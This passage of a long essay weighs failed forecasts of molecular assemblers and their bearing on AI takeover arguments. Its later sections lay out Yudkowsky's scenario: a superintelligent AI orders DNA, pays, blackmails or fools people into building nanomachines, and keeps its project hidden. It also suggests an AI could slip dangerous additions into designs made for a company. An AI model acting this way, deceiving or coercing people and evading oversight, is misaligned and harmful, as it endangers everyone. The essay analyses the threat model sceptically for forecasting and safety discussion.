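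Luu disagreed with Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, mainly about how to count near misses. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky reported grades he had commissioned for predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Luu complained that Karnofsky set near misses aside when they should have counted as misses, and that some of the predictions graded correct were too vague to be wrong. Even after correcting for the near misses, though, Luu found that the three writers had done significantly better than the professional futurists.

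For assemblers this dispute hardly matters. Nobody needs a five-point scale to grade "the first molecular assembler in 2015".

### AI forecasts since 2023

Some recent forecasts of AI progress were too slow and others too fast. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and people with good forecasting records, found in 2026 that experts had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, graded its early predictions and found that events were moving more slowly than predicted.

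Both findings can be true, because the same progress can be faster than some people expected and slower than others did. A critic can therefore find support for calling AI forecasters too timid or too excitable by choosing whom to quote.

AI forecasters also find out sooner when they are wrong. New models come out every few months, and anyone can compare their test scores with a prediction made the year before. Someone who predicted an assembler for 2015 had no such scores to check in 2005, only news of small advances that looked encouraging. AI is also an information technology, which Albright found easier to forecast than other kinds, as did Kott and Perconti. But this advantage applies mainly to gradual, measurable improvements. Forecasting when AI will take over scientific research, for example, is more like forecasting the first assembler, because both concern a single large change.

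## Why did the dates pass without an assembler?

Drexler and his allies mostly blame a lack of funding, which meant that hardly anyone did the work. Physicists whose job is moving atoms mostly blame the difficulty of controlling them. Others blame impatient investors, governments that can no longer run large projects, or the forecasters' own reasoning.

### Where the nanotechnology money went

The complaint about money seems implausible at first, given the size of the US government's nanotechnology budget. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026) puts the total at nearly $47 billion since the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) began in 2001, including the request for 2026. That is more than the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

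The National Nanotechnology Initiative is more an accounting category than a project. Its member agencies add up whatever they spend on understanding or controlling matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres. In 2024 that came to $2.25 billion, of which the National Institutes of Health spent $765 million on medical research. Small companies won grants in 2023 for anti-fog coatings on spacesuit helmets, greenhouse glass that improves crop yields, and paper water filters containing silver, none of which needs an assembler or leads towards one.

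In 2003, Congress came close to ordering a study of assemblers. The House version of the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. According to a NanoBusiness Alliance officer cited in Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image*, leaders of the industry group told Senator John McCain's staff that this section was troublesome. The final Act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years, but it ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead, in which molecules drift together with no machine to position them.

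When critics complained online, the Alliance's president dismissed their story as "an elaborate fantasy". The New Atlantis pointed out that his colleague had already admitted to a reporter that it was true. The Act kept a study of responsible development that covered "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices", so Congress asked how to guard against such machines but not whether anyone could build them.

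The lost clause would have funded only a report, so its loss can't explain much by itself. A National Academy of Sciences committee assessed Drexler's ideas anyway in 2006 and recommended funding experiments. Drexler told GiveWell that the committee had come under pressure to reach a negative conclusion, and that its executive summary omitted the recommendation. He is not a neutral source, but no focused programme followed. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* adds that bills to amend and renew the Act failed in three Congresses.

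### The little that reached assembler research

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle founded the Nanofactory Collaboration in 2001 to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. Some of the clearest public support for such work came from Britain, where the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council agreed to fund three proposals after a week-long workshop on the "Software Control of Matter", according to ScienceBlog's *British Breakthrough Highlights Nanotech Policy Gap*.

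The same council gave a fellowship to Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, to test diamond mechanosynthesis in the laboratory. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally*, the project grew out of discussions with Freitas that began in January 2005, and the experiments were due to start in October 2008. In their 2015 grant application, *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*, Moriarty, Jarvis and colleagues still treated it as an open question whether anyone could build a "matter compiler" that positions atoms one by one.

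In the United States, Zyvex had won some federal contracts and matching money from Texas. But according to Zyvex Labs' *A Milestone for Funding of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2017), no US agency had explicitly offered money for the field until the Department of Energy did so in December 2016. By then, Drexler's date of 2015 had passed.

The U.S. Department of Energy's awards went to work on silicon. One, described in Zyvex Labs' *$2.4 Million Grant Gives Big Boost to Atomic-Level Manufacturing Project*, paid Reza Moheimani of the University of Texas at Dallas to develop faster atomically precise manufacturing with probe microscopes. The department's *CX-101084 Atomically Precise Manufacturing of 2-D Designed Materials* (2018) proposed paying Zyvex to place dopants (impurity atoms that control how silicon conducts) in a single atomic layer. Placing dopants this way is useful for electronics,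 but it isn't a step towards a general-purpose assembler.

Moheimani's grant is about 1/20,000 of the NNI's total. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, the small non-profit where Freitas and Merkle were senior fellows, took in $2,194 in 2013. At its 2015 budget, the NNI spent that much every 46 seconds. These figures exclude private money, including whatever investors put into Zyvex and CBN Nano, which may well be larger.

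Richard Jones objected in 2005 that counting only openly Drexlerian projects misses most of the relevant research. Physicists worldwide had studied surfaces, clusters of atoms and probe microscopy, and their results were directly relevant to the designs in *Nanosystems*. The complaint about money is therefore right only in the narrow sense that nobody ran a large programme to build an assembler. Governments did pay for a lot of the science needed to build one.

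### Did the forecasters make funding a condition?

A few forecasts depended on funding or on people's decisions. Merkle said in 1993 that results might take twenty years if people made the right decisions. Drexler's 1992 estimate of fifteen years assumed heavy funding, but only for the last stage. At the Senate hearing that year, Al Gore said the technologies might help "if we find the resources and political will", according to the newspaper Creative Loafing.

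Most forecasters attached no such condition. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected competition and immediate rewards to keep the work going. The *Wired* panel gave only years, CRN qualified its forecast only with "almost certainly", and Kurzweil extrapolated from a curve. Yudkowsky thought the money was already on its way and moved his date earlier.

Drexler made the condition explicit to Open Philanthropy (2014), saying that the technology would not arrive for a long time without a change in perceptions and research directions. With enough money and agreement on a route, he thought it would be "hard to rule out" success within ten years of the start of a well-run programme. This conditional forecast remains untested because nobody has started the programme. It does not excuse the earlier dates, because predicting the year of an invention includes predicting that someone will fund it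 in time.

### The view from the microscope

Jones agrees that funding bodies never backed Drexler's project as such, but he doesn't think this is the main reason for the delay. He told GiveWell that the science is very hard. His example was Don Eigler, whose work at IBM attracted interest and investment. The funding shrank because the work didn't lead to the advances people had hoped for.

In 2004 Jones had also pointed to a gap in the route to an assembler. Drexler wanted to start with soft, biological molecules and work towards harder materials, while Freitas and Merkle wanted to go straight to diamond. A funder who accepted everything in *Nanosystems* would still have had to guess which approach to fund.

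Moriarty's opinion is especially useful because he had funding to test the idea and agreed with part of it. He credits Drexler with the central insight that mechanical force alone can drive single-atom chemistry, and thinks Smalley misunderstood it. But in September 2014, nearly six years after his experiments were due to start, he told GiveWell that building small three-dimensional objects atom by atom might be possible in about 30 years. He called that estimate optimistic and thought advanced manufacturing was extremely unlikely before then.

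The carbon structures of 2026 suggest that Moriarty may have been too pessimistic about small objects. They are much stronger evidence against the 1992 schedule, in which laboratory researchers allowed a few months for a crude molecular manipulator.

In an online discussion, a physicist who did a doctorate with scanning tunnelling microscopes described practical problems with building from individual atoms. A good vacuum chamber can limit gas molecule hits on any given spot of a sample to about one a week. But a tool reactive enough to build with will also react with the few molecules that reach it. A molecule that sticks nearby can shift the tool's atoms by perhaps 10 picometres, enough to spoil an occasional bond. A clump of atoms often has several stable shapes and may switch between them even when cold, and a tip meant to pick up one atom can pick up several.

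Defenders of Drexler replied that mechanical engineers also complain about friction and build machines anyway. One of the physicist's problems does yield to arithmetic. A molecular ratchet that dispenses single atoms will sometimes run backwards, because heat jostles it. If each forward step releases 20 times the typical thermal energy, the chance of a reversal is roughly

e<sup>−20</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup>.

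If each step uses 20 times the thermal energy, a machine taking a million steps a second will reverse once every eight minutes. Using 40 times the thermal energy reduces that to once every 7,500 years but produces twice the heat. There is no comparable formula for errors caused by dirt or by a tip that changes shape.

Molecular machines were also difficult to design. Another participant compared the task with drug design, which is hard even though a drug usually only has to be the right shape to block a protein. A molecular machine also has to move. Computers have only recently become fast and cheap enough to simulate such machines accurately in a reasonable time.

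None of this proves that the problems are permanent. Experimenters would struggle with a few atoms whether the obstacle was an engineering problem or a fundamental limit, and it may take decades to find out which it was.

### Nothing to sell along the way

Drexler expected assembler research to fund itself as chipmaking had, with sales of each generation of products paying for the development of the next. This did not happen. In an example from the *Semiconductor Digest* column, a seller of nanotweezers had to persuade customers that the tweezers would be vital to a process nobody had invented yet.

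The blogger and investor Peter McCluskey thinks that long delays put off venture capitalists and large companies, and that inventors would have trouble keeping the profits. The first general-purpose assemblers would help people to make better ones, so latecomers could win, much as Microsoft and Apple did after IBM and Bell Labs had done early work on operating systems. Some invented numbers show how quickly this discourages an investor. Suppose that the technology will earn $10 billion in 20 years' time and the investor wants a return of 15 per cent a year:

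- The $10 billion is worth about $610 million today.
- With a 5 per cent chance of success, it is worth about $31 million.
- If the inventor keeps only a tenth of the profits, it is worth about $3 million.

That would not pay for 20 years of research. Jones also wrote in 2008 that machines that worked only in a vacuum at low temperatures would have almost no economic importance.

To survive, a company will sell whatever it can. Zyvex, which once promised an assembler in five to ten years, now offers a control system for patterning silicon.

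### "A Goal Postponed"

*A Goal Postponed*, a fictional scenario from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, describes such a detour. It is one of a set meant to help policymakers prepare, and it seems to date from around 2007, when the events it recounts change from real to invented.

In the story, Zyvex announces in 2011 that it can build flat structures on silicon with every atom in its planned place. DNA construction also advances quickly, and by 2015 a machine costing as little as $10,000 can build a billion-atom structure in a week. Most scientists now accept that molecular machines could build molecules but find the idea uninteresting. Each success draws attention away from the original goal. NNI officials broaden the term "molecular manufacturing" to cover the new techniques, and everyone agrees that it has been a triumph.

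The Nanofactory Collaboration adds carbon atoms to diamond by 2012 and builds its first small chunk in 2018. By 2020 it has not reached 1,000 atoms. Delays drive away funders, which causes more delays. When the group presents a complete blueprint in 2022 and promises a working system within a few years, most people reply that they have heard such promises before.

Parts of the story were good guesses. Freitas and Merkle did help to place carbon atoms, although on silicon and more than a decade later than in the story. The real Nanofactory Collaboration dates the first comprehensive description of a path to a nanofactory to 2025, and its website now describes its long-term goal in the past tense. But the story overstates the rival techniques, since no cheap machine for building billion-atom structures to order appeared. Funders left assembler research for nanoparticles and better chip materials,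 which do different jobs.

The scenario is also hard to reconcile with CRN's own forecasts. In November 2006 CRN said that molecular manufacturing would "almost certainly" exist by 2020, yet around the same time it described in detail how the technology might still not exist in 2022. CRN stressed that its scenarios were not predictions, but if it considered this one plausible enough to plan for, it should not have called molecular manufacturing by 2020 almost certain.

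### Diverted, or too big for any government?

Hall argues that politics pulled nanotechnology off course, as it had with AI. In his account, AI funding grew until it attracted political attention in the 1970s, and people who weren't getting the money got it redirected from the central problem to applications. He blames the "Kefauver Amendment" for banning basic research at the Pentagon's research agency, but he probably means the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research to serve a military purpose.

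Hall says that two decades later the core of Drexler's vision fell out of favour in the same way, and that it was even attacked by people who claimed they could get the same results by a shorter route. He returned to the subject in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, where he blames established scientists for resisting newcomers who threaten their position.

The NanoBusiness Alliance's lobbying and the NNI's budget both support Hall's account. Smalley's public attacks probably made it easier for American funders to avoid assembler research. But American politics explains less about why no other country built an assembler. A British research council funded mechanosynthesis even though the Royal Society was at least as dismissive in 2004 as anyone in Washington. Any other government that believed in assemblers could have tried to build one.

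McCluskey suspects that the American government could not have developed an assembler even if it had wanted to. As he reads *Engines of Creation*, Drexler assumed that at least one country could still run a project like Manhattan or Apollo. McCluskey thinks the United States had this unusual ability only from about 1940 to 1969, and lost it once people stopped fearing an enemy that could conquer them. He used to believe that assemblers would probably exist by now if there had been credible fears in 2001 that Al Qaeda was researching them, but he changed his mind after reading about the Manhattan Project and watching the response to COVID-19. He also blames a loss of trust and shared goals as Christianity weakened, a claim that is much harder to test.

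The Human Genome Project had a single defined goal and a great deal of public money, and it finished ahead of schedule in 2003. Drug companies, several of them with help from an American emergency programme, had vaccines against COVID-19 within a year. But no government ever started an assembler project, so nobody knows whether one would have failed.

A crash programme may also be a poor way to develop an assembler. The atomic bomb's designers began with a nuclear reaction that physicists had already observed, whereas an assembler team in 1992 would first have had to discover most of its chemistry. Adam Marblestone, then at MIT, told GiveWell that a secret, centralised effort would probably be inefficient because early science depends on luck. He gave the example of DNA origami, which helped the whole field and might never have come out of a project with a fixed plan.

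### From "possible" to a date

Drexler's confidence came from physics, but calculations showing that a machine would work don't show how long people will take to build it. A careful forecaster would have allowed for reluctant funders, impatient investors and the difficulty of working with atoms.

The 2006 academy committee identified no specific flaws in Drexler's calculations, but wrote that the speed, error rates and range of reactions of a future system "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It thought the best research path could not be reliably predicted either. The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, and to studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky was right, and the first satellite reached orbit in 1957, 54 years later. Someone who checked his equations in 1903 could have become sure that rockets would work in space,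 but could not have calculated that date from them. Space elevators may also be possible, but nobody has built one.

Drexler did describe a path in 1992, in roughly four stages. Suppose that each had a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time, independently of the others. The chance that all four would do so is

0.7<sup>4</sup> ≈ 24 per cent.

Research delays are usually longer than the time saved by early finishes, so an early finish at one stage might not make up for a late one at another. Four reasonable estimates can therefore add up to a total that is too short.

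### Did they choose dates they would live to see?

The writer Kevin Kelly has proposed that people who hope for a technology tend to predict it will arrive around the latest date they could still expect to be alive. He calls this the "Maes–Garreau law", after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Assembler enthusiasts had an obvious motive to predict such dates, since many expected assemblers to cure ageing. Drexler promised the technology within the lifetimes of "ourselves or our families", and his outer limit of 2036 is the year he turns 81.

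The next table gives the age each forecaster turned, or would turn, in the year of the forecast and in the predicted year.

| Forecaster | Made in | Date | Age when made | Wait (years) | Age at date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | 2010 | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Drexler | 1995 | 2015 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Merkle | 1993 | 2013 | 41 | 20 | 61 |
| Hall | 1995 | 2010 | 41 | 15 | 56 |
| Joy | 2000 | 2020 | 46 | 20 | 66 |
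| Smalley | 1995 | 2000 | 52 | 5 | 57 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2025 | 57 | 20 | 77 |
| Burke | 2013 | 2042 | 77 | 29 | 106 |

Seven of the eight dates fall within a normal lifespan, but this proves little, because almost any 15- or 20-year forecast by someone in middle age would too. Only Kurzweil's date falls near the end of a normal lifespan. If the law held, younger people would also predict longer waits, since they have more years left, but the youngest forecaster gave the second-shortest wait and the oldest gave the longest. Yudkowsky and Joy don't really belong in the test, because they dreaded the technology.

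Eight people are too few to test the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict a technology will arrive late in their own lifetimes, but Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no sign of it in a larger set of AI predictions either. The assembler forecasts better fit a simpler pattern, in which people of all ages tended to say 10 to 20 years. That is soon enough to be exciting but far enough away that nobody expects to see a prototype yet.

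### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of these explanations can be true at once, and several reinforce one another. The chemistry was hard and produced few results, which discouraged funders. Researchers had nothing to sell and no other source of money, so they did few experiments. The forecasters' method left all of this out, which turned an ordinary delay into a series of missed dates.

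Some of the stronger claims conflict. Hall's claim that the field mainly needed its funding restored contradicts McCluskey's claim that the country had lost the ability to use that funding. Drexler's estimate of ten years from the start of a good programme is hard to reconcile with Moriarty's estimate of thirty years for a small object, unless the programme would have completely changed the pace of progress.

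The record doesn't show whether the dates passed for lack of money or because assemblers are hard to build, since either would lead to small budgets and small results. CBN Nano comes closest to a test of the two explanations. It has private and government money, a definite aim and staff who believe in it, and its largest published carbon pattern has 18 atoms. That could be slow progress on a hard problem or quick progress by a small company, and an outsider can't tell which without knowing its budget.

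Jones estimated in 2014 that about £10 million a year for ten years would be enough to make progress, though he did not promise an assembler. GiveWell put the total at about $150 million. The yearly amount, $15 million, was about one per cent of the NNI's annual budget at the time.

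## What does the record say about AI takeover through nanotechnology?

In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI before anyone built assemblers, but by 2008 he was warning that an AI might invent them itself. In this newer argument, an AI far more intelligent than people designs molecular machines, gets someone to make the first ones, and uses what they build to take over the world or kill everyone. This is a conditional forecast that working nanomachines will follow soon after such an AI exists, with no year given for the assembler. Nobody has built such an AI, so the missed dates can't refute the forecast directly, though they may be a reason to trust it less.

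### The argument since 2008

Yudkowsky (2008) described the best-known version of this scenario in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In his story, the AI first solves the protein folding problem, which is to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which promised results within 72 hours, and then pays, blackmails or fools someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The proteins form a crude machine that takes instructions from outside, much like a ribosome. That machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has full molecular nanotechnology.

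Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week once the AI could solve protein folding. He stressed that this was only the route he had thought of himself. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would fit about 19,000 years of thought into that week, and might find a better route.

Yudkowsky had been using mail-order DNA to answer sceptics since 1999. In June of that year, Doug Jones objected in an email discussion that a self-improving AI would still have to wait for someone to design and make faster hardware. Yudkowsky replied that a scanning tunnelling microscope was already connected to the internet, and that anyone could email a DNA sequence and receive the DNA by post.

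Late in 2008, Yudkowsky argued with Robin Hanson about how suddenly an AI could become powerful. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts; "foom" is Yudkowsky's word for the sudden leap. Hanson understood him to claim that one AI could go "within roughly a week" from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world, an increase Hanson put at more than 20 orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right, "unless you're talking about the tail end after the AI gets nanotechnology". He expected the AI to reach a critical point after some years of work, then improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had nanotechnology, and further afterwards.

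Yudkowsky explained why nanotechnology mattered so much in *Total Nano Domination* (Yudkowsky, 2008). A company that writes better software still has to buy its chips and electricity from others, but a factory that builds things from atoms, including its own solar cells, needs almost no outside suppliers. Its owner can therefore improve every part of it in private and use each improvement to make the next.

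Yudkowsky didn't think that self-copying machines alone would give anyone a decisive lead. Robert Freitas calculated that some kinds could spread through the Earth in two days. But if one of a hundred competing groups got them a week before the rest, it would still need weapons or a means of surveillance, which take a great deal of design. Its rivals would also have machines that could make 90 or 99 per cent of their own parts, so no country would suddenly fall far behind. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that people could reach nanotechnology gradually, without anyone gaining such a lead. He worried more about adding minds that ran on the new hardware at 10,000 times human speed and could do a year's design work in under an hour.

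In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, Yudkowsky described bacteria-like machines made of diamond-like material that copy themselves using sunlight. He offered this as a "lower bound" on what a superintelligence could do. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical essay on that scenario, drew on advice from the physicist Philip Moriarty.

The latest version accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, the president of his institute. The book includes a story of how an AI might kill everyone. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the story comes with caveats that it is just one example. The technical case is in an online supplement to the book, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. Algae are already solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and can double their numbers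 in less than a day. Evolution can reach a new design only through small changes that each help on their own, so it has missed many designs that an engineer could find. It also builds with proteins, which hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a much better designer should be able to far surpass the cell.

### How fast is fast enough?

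None of this shows how long the work would take. A takeover requires an AI to get from a design to working machinery before people notice, copy it or respond. Someone can accept that assemblers are possible, that an AI could design them and that it might want to harm people, and still reject this timing premise.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the time needed "a separate question". They claim that a superintelligence on existing hardware could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than a person, which would compress a year of thought into about 53 minutes. It would also have to spend some time on physical tests, but they think this "would not be much hindrance".

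The strong form of the premise, in the 2008 chapter, allows one week. If a laboratory needs 72 hours to deliver, that leaves time for two rounds of orders, so the design has to work on the first or second attempt. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said his core argument didn't need that much speed, and that a leap lasting two years would still support it. This weaker form would allow about 240 rounds of orders. It is far more plausible, but the leap would also be far easier for others to notice.

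### Should a missed date discredit the forecaster?

Some readers use the nanotechnology forecast to judge how much to trust Yudkowsky about AI. In 2022, when Yudkowsky had begun to say in public that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should give this estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is intelligent and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's first example was the nanotechnology forecast. He wrote that in both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon bring doom.

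Garfinkel's other examples include Yudkowsky's hopes of building a superhuman AI by about 2010 and his view, in the debate with Hanson, that a small team with little computing power could build one. Modern AI has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had disowned his early work without discussing what his bad early forecasts implied about his later ones.

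Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was barely 20 at the time and has often disowned his early views. Garfinkel had mentioned his age twice and admitted that the example might be unfair. He kept it because Yudkowsky had thought hard about the subject and helped found an institute because of it, which makes the example more informative than a borrowed opinion would be. He also thought that how people reason in their early twenties is some evidence of how they will reason later. That is reasonable, but such evidence weakens with age, and by 2022 the forecast was more than twenty years old.

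Others objected to the selection. Garfinkel had called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. One commenter argued that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, since people who make no bold claims have nothing to get wrong. He recommended correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence while still taking his general direction seriously. If Yudkowsky's estimates are twice as high as they should be, a claim he holds with 90 per cent confidence drops to 45 per cent, which is still enough to justify a lot of work on the problem.

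Another commenter gave an example where a simple correction fails because a forecaster's exact confidence matters a great deal. Money spent on preventing pandemics that could kill everyone does no good if AI kills everyone anyway. Someone who puts the chance of death by AI at 50 per cent must therefore halve the value of that work, while someone who puts it at 99.99 per cent must divide it by 10,000. The first person values the work 5,000 times as much as the second.

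The two commenters were answering different questions. Anyone can read and check Yudkowsky's argument, so his record is a poor reason to ignore it. The record is still a good reason not to adopt his confidence, especially about how soon nanomachines will work. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he considered extremely high.

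David Shariatmadari also misstated the old forecast in his Guardian article *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), writing that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Yudkowsky gave that as the latest date for the technology to arrive, though he did expect people to misuse it soon afterwards. Shariatmadari fairly acknowledged that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

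### From possible to soon

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about nanotechnology bears a troubling resemblance to the one Drexler made in 1986. Both point to ribosomes as proof that molecular machines can work. Physics and biology support the claim that such machines are possible, but the claim that they will come soon has much weaker support. Drexler based it on competition and a list of laboratory steps, while Yudkowsky and Soares base it on how fast an AI could think.

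They defend their method with the example of Richard Feynman, who in 1959 calculated how small information storage could become. At 100 atoms per bit, everything in all the world's books would fit into a cube 1/200 of an inch (0.127 millimetres) wide. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a modern memory card, which holds 1/57 as much in a storage element 0.6 millimetres on a side. By those figures Feynman's cube is denser by a factor of

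57 × (0.6 ÷ 0.127)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 6,000.

Feynman was right about the direction of data storage when few others saw it, and DNA shows that the storage density he described is possible. But more than sixty years later, memory cards are still thousands of times less dense than that, and nobody could have predicted the delay from the size of an atom. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that physical possibility is "no proof that engineers will be able to do it".

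Reasoning of this kind has sometimes led quickly to a decisive technology. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before chemists split the uranium atom, and the United States had a bomb by 1945. The assembler forecasts amount to little more than one failure, so they can't show how often such reasoning fails, only that forecasters who rely on it can keep giving confident dates for decades while the machine remains far away.

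Yudkowsky had spotted one weak point himself. He wrote in *Total Nano Domination* that Drexler's *Nanosystems* made cautious assumptions about everything except debugging, where it assumed that a broken part would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. The one-week story needs a similar assumption. If the proteins in the vial clump together and do nothing, the AI must find out why, and the person it has tricked into mixing them probably doesn't own the instruments needed to diagnose the failure.

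### How much do forty years of failure count?

The failure to build an assembler in forty years may also be only weak evidence that assemblers are a long way off, because few people have tried to build one. In 2015, GiveWell found only a few small non-profits explicitly working on the subject.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. Call the path "short" if a serious human effort would have had an 80 per cent chance of producing an assembler by now, and "long" if even such an effort would certainly have failed. Start with a 50 per cent chance that the path is short. If people did make a serious effort, the lack of an assembler cuts this to

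(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17 per cent.

Now suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that anyone made such an effort, and that without one there would be a 90 per cent chance of failure even on a short path. The chance of having no assembler today, if the path is short, is then

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83,

and the chance that the path is short falls only to

(0.5 × 0.83) ÷ (0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 45 per cent.

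These numbers are all invented, but they show that the same forty years can be strong evidence or almost none. Because so little work aimed directly at an assembler, the true answer is probably closer to 45 than to 17, though related physics should lower it somewhat below 45.

Laboratory results are better evidence of how hard assemblers are to build than the time that has passed, since they don't depend on a guess about who was trying. In the 2026 carbon experiments, transfers failed millions of times more often than Drexler's minimal assembler could tolerate. That gap would worry an engineer however long the field had been working.

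The Bayesian example also concerns only how long the path to assemblers is for people. Suppose that a superintelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of building assemblers quickly if the human path is short, and a 20 per cent chance if it is long. Before considering the record, the chance that it succeeds quickly is 35 per cent. The record lowers that chance to 34 per cent if people have put little effort into building assemblers, and only to 25 per cent even if they have made a serious effort.

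The main reply to anyone who uses the missed dates against the takeover argument is that the dates were forecasts of what people would do with small budgets and ordinary brains. If an AI worked 10,000 times faster than people, even the 30 years that Moriarty allowed for building small objects atom by atom would shrink to about 26 hours.

### What faster thinking can't speed up

That calculation treats all 30 years as thinking. In 2008, a commenter on *Total Nano Domination* asked how much research time people spend thinking and how much on simulations and physical experiments. He wondered whether faster minds would get results any sooner from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The next table applies his question to a 30-year project, assuming thinking becomes 10,000 times faster and everything else takes as long as before.

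| Share of the work that is thinking | Time needed by the AI |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 15 years |
| 90 per cent | 3 years |
| 99 per cent | about 4 months |
| 99.9 per cent | 12 days |

Even if only one-thousandth of the project is physical work, it takes longer than a week. With a 10,000-fold speedup in thinking, experiments take up nearly all of that time, so an AI that thought a million times faster would save only about one more day.

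In an online discussion, one participant guessed that AI would speed up the development of nanotechnology by at most ten times, which corresponds to the second row. Many experiments have to be done in sequence because each needs a product of the one before. Checking the results is also slow, since instruments that can image single atoms are extremely sensitive to vibration. Others argued that papers from different laboratories don't contain enough information to design a new kind of molecular machine. Many theories would fit the published data, so the AI would have to make measurements to find out which was true.

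In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a better mind needs fewer experiments. He wrote that a well-designed mind should do more "with less sensory data", though it would still need some. He thought that wasting less time on red herrings could speed up science at least a thousandfold, but he limited this claim to "the cognitive part of the process".

The disagreement is largely about how many experiments must happen in sequence. Suppose people would need 1,000 rounds of experiments, each with a three-day wait for a delivery, for a total of 3,000 days, or a little over eight years. If an AI could learn as much from a tenth of the rounds, it would finish in 300 days. This would comfortably satisfy the weak form of the timing premise but miss the strong form by most of a year.

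Some information is hard to get by reasoning alone. The minimal assembler's reactions can fail no more than once in 100 million attempts, and being 95 per cent sure that a reaction meets that limit requires about 300 million attempts without a failure. The AI-controlled microscope at Oak Ridge works at a pace of one attempt a minute, so it would need 570 years. An AI could finish in about seven months with a thousand microscopes, or it could build a faster one, but it would have to acquire the thousand microscopes or do the physical work of building the faster one. A very intelligent designer might avoid the problem with a machine that detects and corrects its own errors, as cells do when they copy DNA.

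Could the AI simulate the experiments instead? Someone who runs a molecular nanotechnology company wrote online that existing chemistry software is nowhere near precise enough to design these reactions reliably. The computing time for sufficiently precise methods would grow with about the seventh power of the size of the system. Doubling the number of atoms multiplies the work by 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, and a computer 10,000 times faster could handle only

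10,000<sup>1/7</sup> ≈ 3.7

times as many atoms.

An AI might find a shortcut, as DeepMind's AlphaFold did for proteins in 2020, when it learned to predict most of their shapes without simulating how they fold. AlphaFold largely achieved the first step in Yudkowsky's 2008 story, which supports his belief that an AI could manage that step. But it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Mechanosynthesis has only a handful of published reactions, so an AI would probably have to produce much of the data first.

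J. Storrs Hall expected a more limited contribution from AI. In an essay for the Foresight Institute, apparently from about 2010, he predicted early laboratory prototypes of nanomachines within a decade if someone made a major, well-funded effort. He thought it more likely that no one would, and in that case he estimated 2030 or even 2040. He wrote that AI "might shorten the time" from the first laboratory machines to major applications. His example of an application was a nanotechnology space suit proposed by Drexler, which would take an enormous amount of engineering to make safe.

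Hall's first stage, getting the first machines to work, requires discovering how particular molecules behave, mostly by experiment. The second stage, turning those machines into products, is largely design work, which an AI could speed up far more, especially once it had machines that could build and test its designs in seconds. AI might therefore make little difference until the first assembler works, but a very large one afterwards.

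If that is right, the missed dates offer only temporary reassurance. An AI starting from the chemistry of 2026 would probably face years of experiments, but it could skip most of them if ordinary laboratories had already built a crude assembler. Each success in mechanosynthesis, including the small ones so far, makes the timing premise a little more plausible for later AIs.

### If the machinery takes years

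What the takeover argument loses first is surprise. When Yudkowsky allowed for a two-year leap, Hanson replied that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month that someone discovers the AI's project and stops it. The chance that it survives is then

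- 99 per cent over a week,
- 0.95<sup>24</sup> ≈ 29 per cent over two years,
- 0.95<sup>120</sup> ≈ 0.2 per cent over ten years.

A long project is therefore a serious problem for an AI that has to hide. But an AI might not have to hide if a company asks it to develop molecular manufacturing. It could then experiment openly for years, with a budget and a staff. The danger would be in what the AI added to the designs, which people would have to find by inspecting them.

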